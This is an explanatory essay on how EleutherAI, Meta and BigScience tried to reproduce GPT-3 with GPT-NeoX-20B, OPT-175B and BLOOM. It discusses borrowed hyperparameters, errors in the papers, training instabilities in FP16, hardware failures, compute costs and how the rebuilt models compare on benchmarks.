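The group trained a new tokenizer on the Pile, with the same vocabulary size as GPT-2's but better suited to computer code and scientific text. It has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which programmers use to indent code. One short Python function takes 55 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 39 with the new one. In a February 2022 draft of the paper, the group reported that the new tokenizer used about 10% fewer tokens on held-out text from the Pile, but made practically no difference on C4, a general collection of web pages. Because loss is averaged over tokens, the model's loss can't be compared directly with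 that of models that divide text differently. Black and colleagues made many design choices with programming in mind, but they never tested the model on it because they had underestimated the difficulty and cost of the coding benchmarks.

The Pile repeats its better sources on purpose, in imitation of GPT-3, and EleutherAI did not remove other duplicates before training. Several teams had recently reported that removing duplicates improved a model, but EleutherAI had seen no noticeable effect at small scale and lacked the resources for a large experiment. The second pass through the Pile then provided some unplanned evidence, since the loss on held-out text kept falling. This suggests that repetition did little visible harm, but Black and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model trained on a cleaned Pile might have done better. They also list GPT-3 as an exception to the practice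 of removing duplicates, although OpenAI's appendix describes removing them.

### Borrowed settings and a misplaced decimal

A 20-billion-parameter model was too expensive to train repeatedly with different settings. Black and colleagues therefore relied on small experiments and on the values that OpenAI had published for GPT-3:

| Setting | GPT-3, 13B | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
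| Layers | 40 | 44 | 96 |
| Layer width | 5,140 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Tokens per batch | 2 million | 3.15 million | 3.2 million |
| Highest learning rate | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.97 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 472 billion | 300 billion |

Black and colleagues interpolated the learning rate between OpenAI's two models but don't give their formula. A straight line between the GPT-3 values gives

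1.0 − 0.4 × (20 − 13) / (175 − 13) ≈ 0.98

in units of 10⁻⁴. If model size is measured on a logarithmic scale instead, the result is about 0.93. The table's value of 0.97 lies between the two.

The text of the paper, however, gives the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, ten times lower. Interpolation can't produce that value, because it is far below both of OpenAI's values. The paper's appendix lists the learning rate as 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, which equals 0.97 × 10⁻⁴, and gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ as the minimum, which the rate reaches by the end of training. The figure in the text is therefore either the final learning rate or, more likely, a mistake in the exponent. The February draft has the same contradiction.

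A reader can resolve this quickly by checking the configuration file, which EleutherAI also released. A team with only the text might have trained a large model at a tenth of the intended learning rate. The run probably would not have crashed, and the team could have blamed the slow progress on its data or code. Published descriptions can mislead a rebuilding team even when their authors try to disclose everything.

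The paper also contains minor errors. The text gives 1,538 sequences per batch, but the configuration works out to 1,536. The paper reports total carbon emissions both as 31.73 metric tons and as just under 35, which is the same amount in US short tons.

Correctly copied settings can also be wrong for a different model. Black and colleagues wrote that theirs were almost certainly not optimal, since they had changed the architecture, data and tokenizer. In the draft they named some settings that might be wrong. Weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero during training, was a tenth as strong as in GPT-3. They had chosen the batch size for speed, and it may have been too large for the model's size. OpenAI had published GPT-3's settings, but EleutherAI also needed to know how to adjust them. Black and colleagues called much of the knowledge needed to train large models "effectively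 a folk art", available only to staff at a few companies.

### A mistake in the finished model

The network also contains a part that nobody intended to build. Layer normalization rescales the numbers that enter a step of the network so that they stay in a steady range, using a scale and an offset that the model learns. In GPT-J, the attention and feed-forward steps share one normalization. With x as the layer's input and LN as normalization, the intended formula was

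x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

Because of an oversight in the code, the group actually trained

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

The second normalization added only about 540,000 parameters to a model of 20 billion. By the time the group noticed it, the training run was too far along to restart. Later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance, so the mistake was probably harmless. It still matters to anyone writing new software to run the model, because the trained weights only work properly with both normalizations. The February draft describes the parallel layers without mentioning the second normalization. Black and colleagues disclosed it in the version they posted in April, but until then an outsider would have had to find it in the code.

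Another bug affected the model after training. EleutherAI had stored the weights in pieces across several GPUs, and the code that merged them lowered the model's performance, so the release post made the model look worse than it was. The group used the unmerged weights for the paper's results, but people still asked for some time afterwards why the model had done so poorly.

### Megatron-11B: weights without working code

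EleutherAI had a similar problem with another group's release when it looked for models to compare with its own. The comparison covered publicly accessible English models with at least 10 billion parameters. Megatron-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, qualified because Meta had released its weights, along with code for running it. But Black and colleagues found that the released code did not work. They could not get the model to run, so they left it out.

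The group had just trained a larger model with software from the same Megatron family, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. To use published weights, a program must arrange them in exactly the right network, split the text into the same tokens used in training, and correctly join any pieces stored separately. If the supplied program fails, an outsider has to work out these details again, and a mistake may produce poor text rather than an error message.

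The case doesn't show how hard the repair would have been, because EleutherAI wanted Megatron-11B only as a point of comparison and had little reason to spend weeks on it. Black and colleagues also mention hearing that it performed worse than GPT-J, which suggests somebody had managed to run it.

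## OPT-175B: Meta rebuilds GPT-3 at full size

In May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, a model with as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 and the same 96 layers. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) state in *OPT* that they aimed to replicate the size and performance of the GPT-3 models, and on average OPT's scores came close to GPT-3's. Meta also trained eight smaller versions, with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Anyone could download these, but researchers had to apply for the weights of the largest model.

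Along with the models, Meta published the team's logbook, 114 pages of notes on what went wrong from day to day and how the engineers responded. OpenAI published nothing like it for GPT-3. Readers can use the logbook to check how much of the work a team could have done by following OpenAI's paper.

### Five engineers and three months

Susan Zhang, who planned the project, described it at a workshop in December 2022. According to an unofficial record of the talks (Teague 2022, *Has It Trained Yet?*), Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. The paper's contribution list credits five people with the training infrastructure and early trials: Naman Goyal, Myle Ott, Stephen Roller, Sam Shleifer and Zhang. Mikel Artetxe, Moya Chen, Punit Singh Koura, Kurt Shuster and Daniel Simig joined them to train and monitor the large model. The other nine of the 19 authors worked on data,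 evaluation, writing and the release.

If the first five worked full-time for three months and the other five for the two months of the main run, the model took at most 25 person-months, apart from data and evaluation. That is very little for a model of this size, but the engineers built on earlier work. In 2021 Meta had trained ordinary language models with up to 13 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.1 trillion. Eleven of the nineteen OPT authors, including Goyal, Ott and Shleifer, had also worked on the paper about those models. The team also used Nvidia's Megatron code and thanked nine people for resolving infrastructure problems.

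The engineers calculated that training would take about 33 days without interruption, which left them two months to prepare. They used about one of those months, during which they made some ten false starts. They then began run 11, their first attempt at the full training run, but switched to run 12, which produced the released model. In all, they abandoned about eleven runs, most of them short.

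### Thirty-four days of work in two months

*OPT-175B*, a technical note on the project, dates the training from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and takes the amount of computation, 4.30 × 10²³ operations, from the team's final update. Zhang and colleagues used 992 A100s at up to 147 trillion operations per second each. At that speed the run should have taken

4.30 × 10²³ / (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.95 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 34 days

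The two dates are 63 days apart, so the cluster did about 54% of the work it could have done at full speed. Zhang has said the run took 56 days, which would raise the figure to 61%. The seven-day difference may be the time spent on run 11, since a month of false starts plus 63 days fills the three months Meta had allotted. The lost time includes hours when the machines were idle, periods when they ran slowly, and training that the team discarded when it went back to an earlier checkpoint.

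The operation count also shows that the model processed about 300 billion tokens, which is the length of the paper's learning-rate schedule and the same as for GPT-3. Some summaries give 180 billion, but that is how many tokens the team collected. By the formula for training with recalculated activations, 8ND, 300 billion tokens would need 4.2 × 10²³ operations, close to the count, while 180 billion would need only 2.5 × 10²³. The model must therefore have gone through its data about 1.7 times.

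During active training, the GPUs ran at 47% of their theoretical peak, compared with 37.5% for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta's engineers combined tensor parallelism with fully sharded data parallelism, a Meta technique in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights and optimizer state and fetches the rest of a layer when it needs it. They did not use pipeline parallelism. The GPT-3 paper described OpenAI's parallelism setup too vaguely for anyone to copy it.

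The 34 days come to about 810,000 GPU-hours and the full 63 days to 1.5 million, compared with 176,000 for EleutherAI's final run. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes the logbook, includes the team's warning that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that figure covers the whole cluster, the 63 days cost about $3.8 million and the three months about $5.5 million.

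Zhang and colleagues estimated that the total cost, including trials, smaller models and downtime, was roughly double that of the final model. The smaller models probably account for much of the difference. Together they have 120 billion parameters, so training them on the same amount of text would take about two-thirds of the computation that OPT-175B needed. The search for a working method may therefore have been a fairly small part of the total cost. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta warns that experiments in some projects can use ten times as much computation as the final model.

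### The first eleven runs

The team began with settings from earlier work at Meta and moved gradually towards OpenAI's. It tried weaker weight decay and different limits on the size of updates, and often went back to its earlier values. The GPT-3 paper helped because it listed most of these values. According to the course notes, the team had no time for a broad search, so it ended up following other groups' published settings as closely as it could.

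Some of the early comparisons were worthless, however, because the code for tensor parallelism contained a bug. Such a bug can make a program calculate the wrong thing while still running normally, so the engineers had been judging settings by unreliable results. OpenAI's paper could not have helped them find it, because OpenAI had not released its training code and Meta's code was different anyway.

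Run 11 combined the team's best guesses, but training soon became unstable. The engineers lowered the limit for gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when the gradient is too large. With limit c and gradient g, the rule is

if ‖g‖ > c, replace g with g × c/‖g‖

Lowering c from 1.0 to 0.3 shrinks a gradient of size 1, which previously passed unchanged, to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped early in training. OpenAI had published a limit of 1.0 and did not mention changing it.

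The engineers also replaced the activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer. They switched from GELU, a smooth curve, to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. *Lessons from OPT logbook*, one reader's summary, attributes the choice of ReLU to trouble with a smooth activation function in 16-bit training. The team kept ReLU in the final model, which was a departure from GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper refers readers to the design of GPT-2, which uses GELU.

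The team also brought the model closer to GPT-3 by replacing the fixed sine-wave patterns that marked word positions with learned position vectors like GPT-3's. If the team had followed the published design more strictly, it would have used learned vectors from the start.

### How closely run 12 followed the recipe

By the time the team settled on run 12, its settings resembled OpenAI's but were not identical:

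| Setting | GPT-3, 175B | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 96 × 12,288 | 96 × 12,288 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Warm-up of the learning rate | 375 million tokens | about 4 billion tokens |
| Tokens per batch | 32,000, rising to 3.2 million | 2 million throughout |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 1.0, at times 0.3 |
| Activation | GELU | ReLU |

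The largest difference is in the learning rate, which peaked at twice OpenAI's. A high rate makes training faster but less stable. Engineers normally lower it for smaller batches, but Meta combined a higher rate with a smaller batch. Zhang and colleagues say they changed batch sizes mostly for computational efficiency, but give no reason for doubling the rate. Meta was more cautious about the warm-up, during which the rate rises from zero, and made it longer than OpenAI's.

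### Divergences and the falling scale factor

Run 12 diverged repeatedly. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and continued. They had planned for the rate to decline smoothly, but it ended up with a series of manual cuts. The paper's curves show that these cuts clearly affected the model's performance on held-out text.

The GPT-3 paper gave a lower learning rate to start with, which might have prevented some of the divergences, but nobody repeated the run to find out. The paper didn't explain how to rescue a run that had already gone wrong. OpenAI described a fixed schedule and reported no divergences, so readers can't tell whether GPT-3 had none or OpenAI left them out.

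Much of the trouble showed up in Meta's number format, FP16, which rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient equally, then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. Meta used a dynamic version, which lowers the factor whenever a gradient becomes too large for FP16 and raises it after a series of successful steps. If gradients keep overflowing, the factor falls towards zero.

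Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences often coincided with such a collapse and a sudden growth in the output of the network's last layer. They therefore looked for a checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's output shrank again. Resetting the factor by hand stopped the divergence in some runs but not others.

BF16 usually needs no such factor because its range is wider. The A100s supported it, and Teague reports that not using it was an oversight. Meta couldn't have learned this solution from the GPT-3 paper, because OpenAI trained on V100s, which don't support BF16. BigScience ran into similar trouble with FP16 at about the same time.

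The team also tried changing the optimizer mid-run. OpenAI and Meta both used Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step using a record of its past gradients. Meta's engineers switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses only the current gradient, or to an approximation of it by Teague's account. Progress soon stalled, and they went back to Adam. OpenAI's paper had specified Adam and its settings, so a team that fully trusted the paper would not have tried the switch.

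Switching to a newer version of Megatron was more successful. It made training faster and kept the network's activations smaller. These gains came from software improvements made during the run, not from the recipe in any published paper.

### Broken machines and the on-call rota

Over two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. From the difference between those two numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. Together, that makes about one restart every 14 hours. If each machine held the usual eight GPUs, the run used 124 machines at a time, and the engineers replaced nearly that many.

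One faulty machine can stop all the others, because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They learned to keep some GPUs in reserve, which probably explains why the run used 992 of the 1,024 GPUs that Meta supplied, leaving 32 spares. BigScience kept the same number for BLOOM.

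The engineers took turns on call and spent long periods of the day watching the loss curves and the state of the cluster. Typical logbook entries record that a node had gone down or that someone had replaced one. In a Hacker News discussion started by nharada, one reader quotes an entry saying that the cloud provider had accidentally deleted the entire cluster while trying to supply spare machines. The GPUs were in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Zhang said at the workshop that the team had no access to some of the hardware and software it depended on.

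The GPT-3 paper describes the cluster in one sentence and doesn't mention failures, replacements or staff on call. With better documentation, Meta might have prepared spares and automatic restarts earlier, but it would still have had to write the software for its own cluster.

Meta's later experience suggests that much of the lost time was avoidable. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* covers 54 days of training for Llama 3, on about 16 times as many GPUs as OPT used. Training was interrupted hundreds of times but was productive more than 90% of the time. Hardware still failed, and Meta (2025) attributes over 66% of Llama 3's interruptions to it, but the company had become much better at recovering from failures. The comparison is rough because OPT also lost time to divergences.

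### What small models could not predict

Small experiments did help the team with its data. Before the main run, the engineers tested smaller models in what they called "kitchen-sink" runs, which exposed serious problems in the dataset. At 1.3 billion parameters, some parts of the Pile caused sudden spikes in the gradients, so the team left those parts out. It also found that the Pile was particularly full of duplicates and removed them, which EleutherAI had not done. OpenAI's paper gave general advice on removing duplicates, but it came out before the Pile existed and so didn't cover that dataset's problems.

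The same approach worked badly for training settings, because values that suited a small model did not always suit a large one. At the workshop, Zhang said the hardest part of the project was the problems that appeared only at scale, because the team often could not reproduce them on smaller models. The team then had to diagnose them on the full cluster, where each trial was expensive.

The 66-billion-parameter model, which Meta also restarted several times during training, was even less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one, so a team couldn't assume that training becomes less stable with every increase in size. The engineers were also surprised that the best settings seemed to differ between V100 and A100 GPUs. That would make even a perfect account of GPT-3's training less useful to a team with newer chips.

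The logbook is similarly limited as a guide for others, because it records everything Meta tried but doesn't show which changes another team would need to copy. Zhang said that the team had no formal process for its experiments and made most decisions by arguing them out. The team often changed something mid-run and could not afford a second run without the change for comparison. Zhang and colleagues suspect that other developers leave such changes out of their papers for this reason.

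## BLOOM: a public supercomputer and a failed 104-billion-parameter trial

Meta finished training OPT-175B in FP16 despite repeated divergences. BigScience abandoned a 104-billion-parameter trial model that kept diverging in the same format. It then switched to a different number format and different hardware, and trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model of 46 natural and 13 programming languages, with few problems.

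BLOOM matches GPT-3 less closely than OPT does. BigScience took most of its training settings from OpenAI's paper, but it wanted a multilingual model and tested changes to the architecture instead of copying it. The project is therefore better evidence about the engineering that any model of this size needs than about recovering OpenAI's method.

### Twelve hundred participants and a small training team

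BigScience began when GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, granted it computing time. *BLOOM* (2024), the collaboration's journal paper on the model, reports more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly to the project's releases. The participants formed 30 working groups on subjects including law and the environment.

Much of this effort went into the training text. Participants found 252 sources, many of them at hackathons. Any three fluent speakers of a language could add it if they took on choosing and processing its sources, and fluent speakers also set the filters for each language. The resulting collection, ROOTS, has 498 datasets with 1.6 terabytes of text. BigScience can distribute only 223 of the datasets, so anyone attempting an exact rerun has to apply for access to the rest.

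Far fewer people worked on the training itself. The preprint, *BLOOM* (2022), lists 28 contributors under engineering and 22 under architecture, or 46 people in total, since four appear under both. The 28 include staff of the supercomputing centre and the developers of the software. Joining the engineering group did not by itself give a volunteer access to the machine, because of national restrictions that BigScience's *Engineering scaling* describes as "quite strong".

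The core team was more than half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees who worked on the training from start to finish. Seven people working for the project's 14 months would have put in about eight person-years, roughly four times the upper estimate for OPT-175B. However, Meta's engineers could build on the large models they had trained the year before.

Hugging Face also names six outsiders as the engineering foundation of the project. Olatunji Ruwase, Jeff Rasley and Samyam Rajbhandari had worked on DeepSpeed, Deepak Narayanan and Jared Casper on Megatron-LM, and Rémi Lacroix was at IDRIS, the centre that runs Jean Zay. DeepSpeed's developers spent many weeks working on what BigScience needed. The Megatron-LM team answered BigScience's questions, and the developers of PyTorch, the library on which both are built, fixed several bugs for the project. EleutherAI had used much of the same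 software, but BigScience could ask the developers to change it.

### The trial that kept diverging

After training a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens as an engineering test, BigScience moved to 104 billion parameters. It says it made this model extra wide to learn how to deal with instability. BigScience's published *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) shows that the trial was under way by 24 September 2021. The trial ran on V100s, so BigScience could not use BF16.

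The loss repeatedly spiked. Sometimes it returned to its earlier level after about 2,000 steps and kept falling, but more often it never recovered. In other cases it drifted upwards without a spike. Going back to an earlier checkpoint usually only delayed the failure.

One cause was the initialization, the random numbers that fill the network before training. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum over h inputs, where h is the layer's width. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the weights have a standard deviation of σ, the output has a typical size of σ√h. Megatron-LM's default for σ was 0.02 at any width. The trial model was 11,600 wide, so its outputs would have started at about 2.2, and large values can grow further from layer to layer. BigScience took a different rule from an earlier paper:

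σ = √(2 / (5h))

With this rule, σ√h is about 0.63 at every width. The rule gives the trial model a σ of 0.0059, less than a third of the default. For a layer 1,000 wide it gives exactly 0.02, which may be why the default had caused little trouble in smaller models. BigScience's engineers write in *tr11 176B ML*, the working notes for the main run, that they could not get past the first few thousand steps in the trial until they found that the default was too large. The GPT-3 paper gives no value for σ.

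BigScience also suspected the learning rate. The trial had started with a peak of 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, the rate OpenAI published for its 175-billion-parameter model. In mid-October, BigScience started a run at half that rate. It went better until about step 11,500, when a huge spike set it back by roughly 2,000 steps. The team then put the run on hold to try other ideas.

Many of those ideas made little difference. Changing the random seed usually moved the problem to another point in the run. The team found no benefit from adjusting Adam's settings, weight decay or gradient clipping. It also tried a longer warm-up, a different ratio of width to depth, and curriculum learning, which starts a model on easier material.

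One proposal dealt directly with the limited range of FP16. Attention divides the product of the query and key vectors, q · k, by a fixed number s, which is about 11 for attention heads the size of BLOOM's. The product can overflow before the division brings it back into range. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, describe a suggestion by Corby Rosset to divide both vectors first:

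(q/√s) · (k/√s) = (q · k)/s

The answer is the same, but the numbers on the way to it stay smaller.

BigScience found a more useful fix by accident. In early November, judging by the dates in its *tr8b-104B-logs*, the team tested bitsandbytes, a library that saves memory by storing the optimizer's records in 8 bits. The library's version of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, also applied layer normalization to the vectors, which made training much more stable. BigScience kept the normalization but never used the 8-bit optimizer, because DeepSpeed already saved that memory in another way.

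### How much to blame on FP16

Hugging Face concluded from these months that "training huge LLM models in FP16 is a no-no." The DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM teams, who wrote the tools, gave BigScience the same advice after training a 530-billion-parameter model. A team working from the GPT-3 paper alone would have had to discover this for itself.

The evidence for the lesson is weaker than its wording suggests. BLOOM differed from the trial in number format, GPUs, position encoding and initialization, and it had the extra normalization from the start. Nobody trained the 104-billion-parameter model again in BF16 with everything else unchanged. The *BLOOM* paper presents FP16 as a hypothesized cause of the instability, although it also reports that BF16 solved the problem. Bekman and Foreman regard the smaller initialization as another important reason for the main run's stability.

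Judging by other models, FP16 seems to make training at this size much harder but still possible. OPT-175B completed its training in FP16. BigScience also used FP16 for its five smaller BLOOM models, which had up to 7.1 billion parameters.

Researchers have since looked for ways to study such failures with far less computation than BigScience's trial used. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce large models' instabilities in small ones. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) reports that sudden instabilities also occur in newer low-precision number formats, particularly in runs that use more computation. In an example from the Kempner Institute, training stays stable in BF16 but becomes unstable in an 8-bit format. A team that knows why BLOOM worked may therefore have to solve a similar problem again if it wants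 the speed of newer chips.

### An optimizer written in January

BigScience expected to get A100s for the main run, which would let it use BF16. DeepSpeed had no suitable optimizer for the format, so Ruwase wrote one in January 2022, about two months before training began.

The main difficulty was adding up gradients. Each copy of BLOOM processed a full batch in 128 portions, and the program had to sum the gradients from all of them before it updated the weights. BF16 keeps so few digits that it has no number between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A running total of ones would stop growing there, and each addition would lose much of its precision well before that. Ruwase's optimizer therefore kept the total in 32-bit numbers, which took four extra bytes per parameter, or about 15 of the 80 gigabytes on each GPU.

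The rest of the software was not ready for BF16 either. The current PyTorch release at the time came with a communication library that could not exchange BF16 numbers between GPUs, so BigScience began the three-month run with a test version of the next release. It also used unreleased DeepSpeed code from Ruwase's development branch.

### Choosing a design for a million GPU-hours

The size of the model followed from the grant. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, describe an allocation of 18 weeks on 52 machines with eight A100s each. They set four machines aside as spares, which left

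48 × 8 × 18 × 7 × 24 = 1,161,216 GPU-hours

They expected each GPU to perform 100 trillion useful operations per second, not counting those spent recalculating activations. Allowing for a safety margin, they estimated a total of 3.9 × 10²³ operations, 23% more than the 6ND count for GPT-3.

Their own scaling curves suggested spending this on a model with 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. The team chose more text instead, between 300 and 400 billion tokens, so that the rarer languages would not get too little. With 350 billion, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives

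N = 3.9 × 10²³ / (6 × 3.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 186 billion parameters

The engineers then timed 20 model shapes of roughly this size on the hardware. They rejected the fastest of the three finalists because its attention heads were much larger than those of other models. Of the other two, they chose the one with 70 layers and a width of 14,336, which ran 3% faster than the deeper one.

They could not afford to compare architectures at full size, so they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, in most cases on 112 billion tokens. One such run takes about 8.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/450 of the budget for BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues scored each model on 27 tasks without worked examples, on which random guessing would get 33.3%:

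| Choice | Average scores | Used in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Word position | none 41.23, rotary 41.46, learned 41.71, ALiBi 43.70 | ALiBi |
| Activation | GELU 42.79, SwiGLU 42.95 | GELU |
| Extra layer norm | without 43.46, with 42.24 | with |
| Training languages | English only 41.72, multilingual 38.55 | multilingual |

The position encoding was the only design choice based on the scores. BLOOM used ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. ALiBi scored two points higher than the learned position vectors used in GPT-3. Rotary embeddings, which had worked well for EleutherAI, scored slightly lower than learned vectors here.

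The team rejected SwiGLU, a newer activation function, because it seemed to slow training. The team later found that the slowdown came mainly from the layer width used in the test, 5,456, which does not divide evenly among a GPU's processing units. Le Scao and colleagues ultimately recommended SwiGLU for future models. Multilingual training lowered scores on the test tasks, which were all in English, but the project's purpose required it.

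The extra layer norm, which had steadied the 104-billion-parameter trial, lowered the small model's score by 1.2 points, about an eighth of that model's lead over random guessing. BigScience kept it in BLOOM to avoid instability, although *BLOOM* says that BF16 may have made it unnecessary. The engineers could not add it later if training became unstable, because it has trained weights of its own and has to be there from the start. Testing BLOOM without it would have taken a large trial on A100s, and the engineers did not get those until just before the run. Keeping it was a sensible precaution, but a later team that copied BLOOM's design would also copy a fix it might not need.

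BigScience later acknowledged in its journal paper that results from its small experiments at 1.3 billion parameters might not hold at 176 billion. After BLOOM's training ended, other researchers had reported that models above 6.7 billion parameters develop unusually large values in some of their features, while small models do not.

The choice of size was also outdated by revised scaling laws that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Under those laws, the best model for the same compute budget would have had about 50 billion parameters and been trained on about a trillion tokens. BigScience could hardly have trained such a model, since ROOTS contained only about 341 billion tokens.

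### The two months before the start

Hugging Face calls the last two months of preparation the hardest part of the project. The grant covered a fixed period, so every day of delay would have shortened the training. The team could not use the A100s until the last moment, and then had to debug the new optimizer on them while other faults appeared.

Some of these faults showed up only on the full cluster. On more than about 40 machines, the program sometimes stopped without an error message that pointed to the cause. The engineers got around this with a setting that makes the processor wait for each GPU operation to finish before starting the next. The processor normally queues operations in advance to save time, so the setting should have slowed training, but it had almost no effect. BigScience's notes still describe the fault as "some complex hanging problem", which suggests that the team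 did not fully understand it.

The engineers also split the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups. Hugging Face says this prevented another hang, while *BLOOM* gives excessive use of processor memory as the reason. The two explanations may describe the same fault, but an outsider deciding whether the change is necessary cannot tell whether they do.

BigScience split each copy of BLOOM across 48 GPUs, with four-way tensor and twelve-way pipeline parallelism, and ran eight copies at once. The multilingual tokenizer had about 250,000 entries, which made the embedding table larger than a whole layer. The GPUs at the two ends of the pipeline had to hold this table as well as their layers, so they used far more memory than the rest. The engineers solved this by counting the table as a layer at each end, which gave 72 layers in all, or six per pipeline stage.

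Training was slow on this arrangement with a batch-size schedule copied from GPT-3. OpenAI had started with batches of 32,000 tokens and gradually increased them, and BigScience planned to do the same. But batches that small leave most of a twelve-stage pipeline idle. Each GPU managed about 8 trillion operations per second, compared with around 150 trillion at full batch size, and the run would have stayed slow for more than three days. BigScience started with batches of about 390,000 tokens instead and reached 73 trillion operations per second per GPU. OpenAI had published its setting clearly, but whether another team could practically use it depended on how that team divided the model among its GPUs.

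### The main run

Training started on 11 March 2022 on 384 A100s. The team finished the first pass through the data on 28 June and continued into July on repeated text because they still had computing time. In total, BLOOM processed 366 billion tokens.

*BLOOM* puts the run at 1,082,990 GPU-hours. That equals 384 GPUs working for 117 and a half days, which fits the dates, so the figure probably includes the time when the machines were idle. At full speed, one step took about 105 seconds and processed 4.2 million tokens. The whole run would then have taken

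(366 × 10⁹ / 4.19 × 10⁶) × 105 seconds ≈ 9.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 106 days

The cluster therefore did about 90% of the work it could have done, compared with 54% to 61% for OPT-175B. The shortfall includes losses from the slow, small batches at the start of training as well as from breakdowns.

One or two GPUs failed each week. The software saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every three hours, and a crash is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it cost an hour and a half of training. The expected share of lost work is

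failures per hour × checkpoint interval / 2

At one to two failures every 168 hours, the run lost 0.9% to 1.8% of its training time, or between 25 and 50 hours in total (roughly 10,000 to 19,000 GPU-hours). Spare machines kept the loss from growing much larger, because training could resume on them while the centre's staff replaced the broken GPUs.

BigScience had planned to save a checkpoint only every 250 steps, which takes more than seven hours at full speed. That would have raised the expected loss to between 2% and 4%. The engineers reconsidered after they lost several hours to a crash one night. Saving more often filled the disk faster, so somebody had to keep deleting old checkpoints.

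Software faults and full disks caused fewer but longer stops. A bug in PyTorch's data loading and a lack of disk space each led to interruptions of five to ten hours, three to seven times as long as the average crash. A smaller problem was that the cluster's scheduling program let only the person who had started a job stop it. The engineers made the training program check for a particular file before each step and shut down if the file existed, so any of them could end the run by creating it.

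One person was usually enough to watch the training. The team had members in Europe and on the west coast of Canada, so their working hours covered most of the day and nobody had to be on call. The loss spiked only once and recovered quickly.

BLOOM's stable training is hard to trace to a single decision. BLOOM used OpenAI's published learning rate, warm-up length, weight decay and gradient clipping, while Meta had doubled the learning rate. This suggests that Meta's higher rate may have caused some of its divergences. But the 104-billion-parameter trial had also started at OpenAI's rate and failed, so that rate alone was not enough to keep a model stable in FP16.

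The preparation also used a lot of computing. BigScience estimated that the final training run produced about 37% of the project's carbon emissions from computation, and that intermediate models, evaluation and other work produced the rest. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, the whole project used about 2.7 times as much computing as the final run, compared with Meta's estimate of two times for OPT.

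## How close the GPT-3 rebuilds came

EleutherAI and Meta each compared their model with GPT-3 on standard language tasks. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scored roughly what a GPT-3 model of its size might have scored, and Meta's OPT-175B came within about 2% of the full-sized GPT-3. Both results are uncertain because changing the scoring method can shift a model's score by more than the gap between two models.

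### GPT-NeoX-20B and the models OpenAI sold

When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, it published the model's percentage accuracy on seven tests. Curie and Davinci are two of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its paid API, and FairSeq-13B is a language model that Meta trained in 2021.

| Test | Curie | FairSeq-13B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 69.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
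| ANLI, round 1 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35.5 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 36.8 |
| WSC | 49.5 | 55.4 | 50.0 | 59.2 |
| WinoGrande | 64.6 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 54.8 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Average | 48.6 | 50.4 | 49.3 | 54.0 |

The averages make the models look closer than they are because they include points a model could get by guessing. Guessing gets 33% on ANLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and no model did much better. It gets 50% on WSC and WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two things a word refers to, and 25% on HellaSwag, where it picks one of four endings to a description of an everyday scene. Guessing on every task would average about 32%. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 17 points above that, and Davinci scored 22 points above it.

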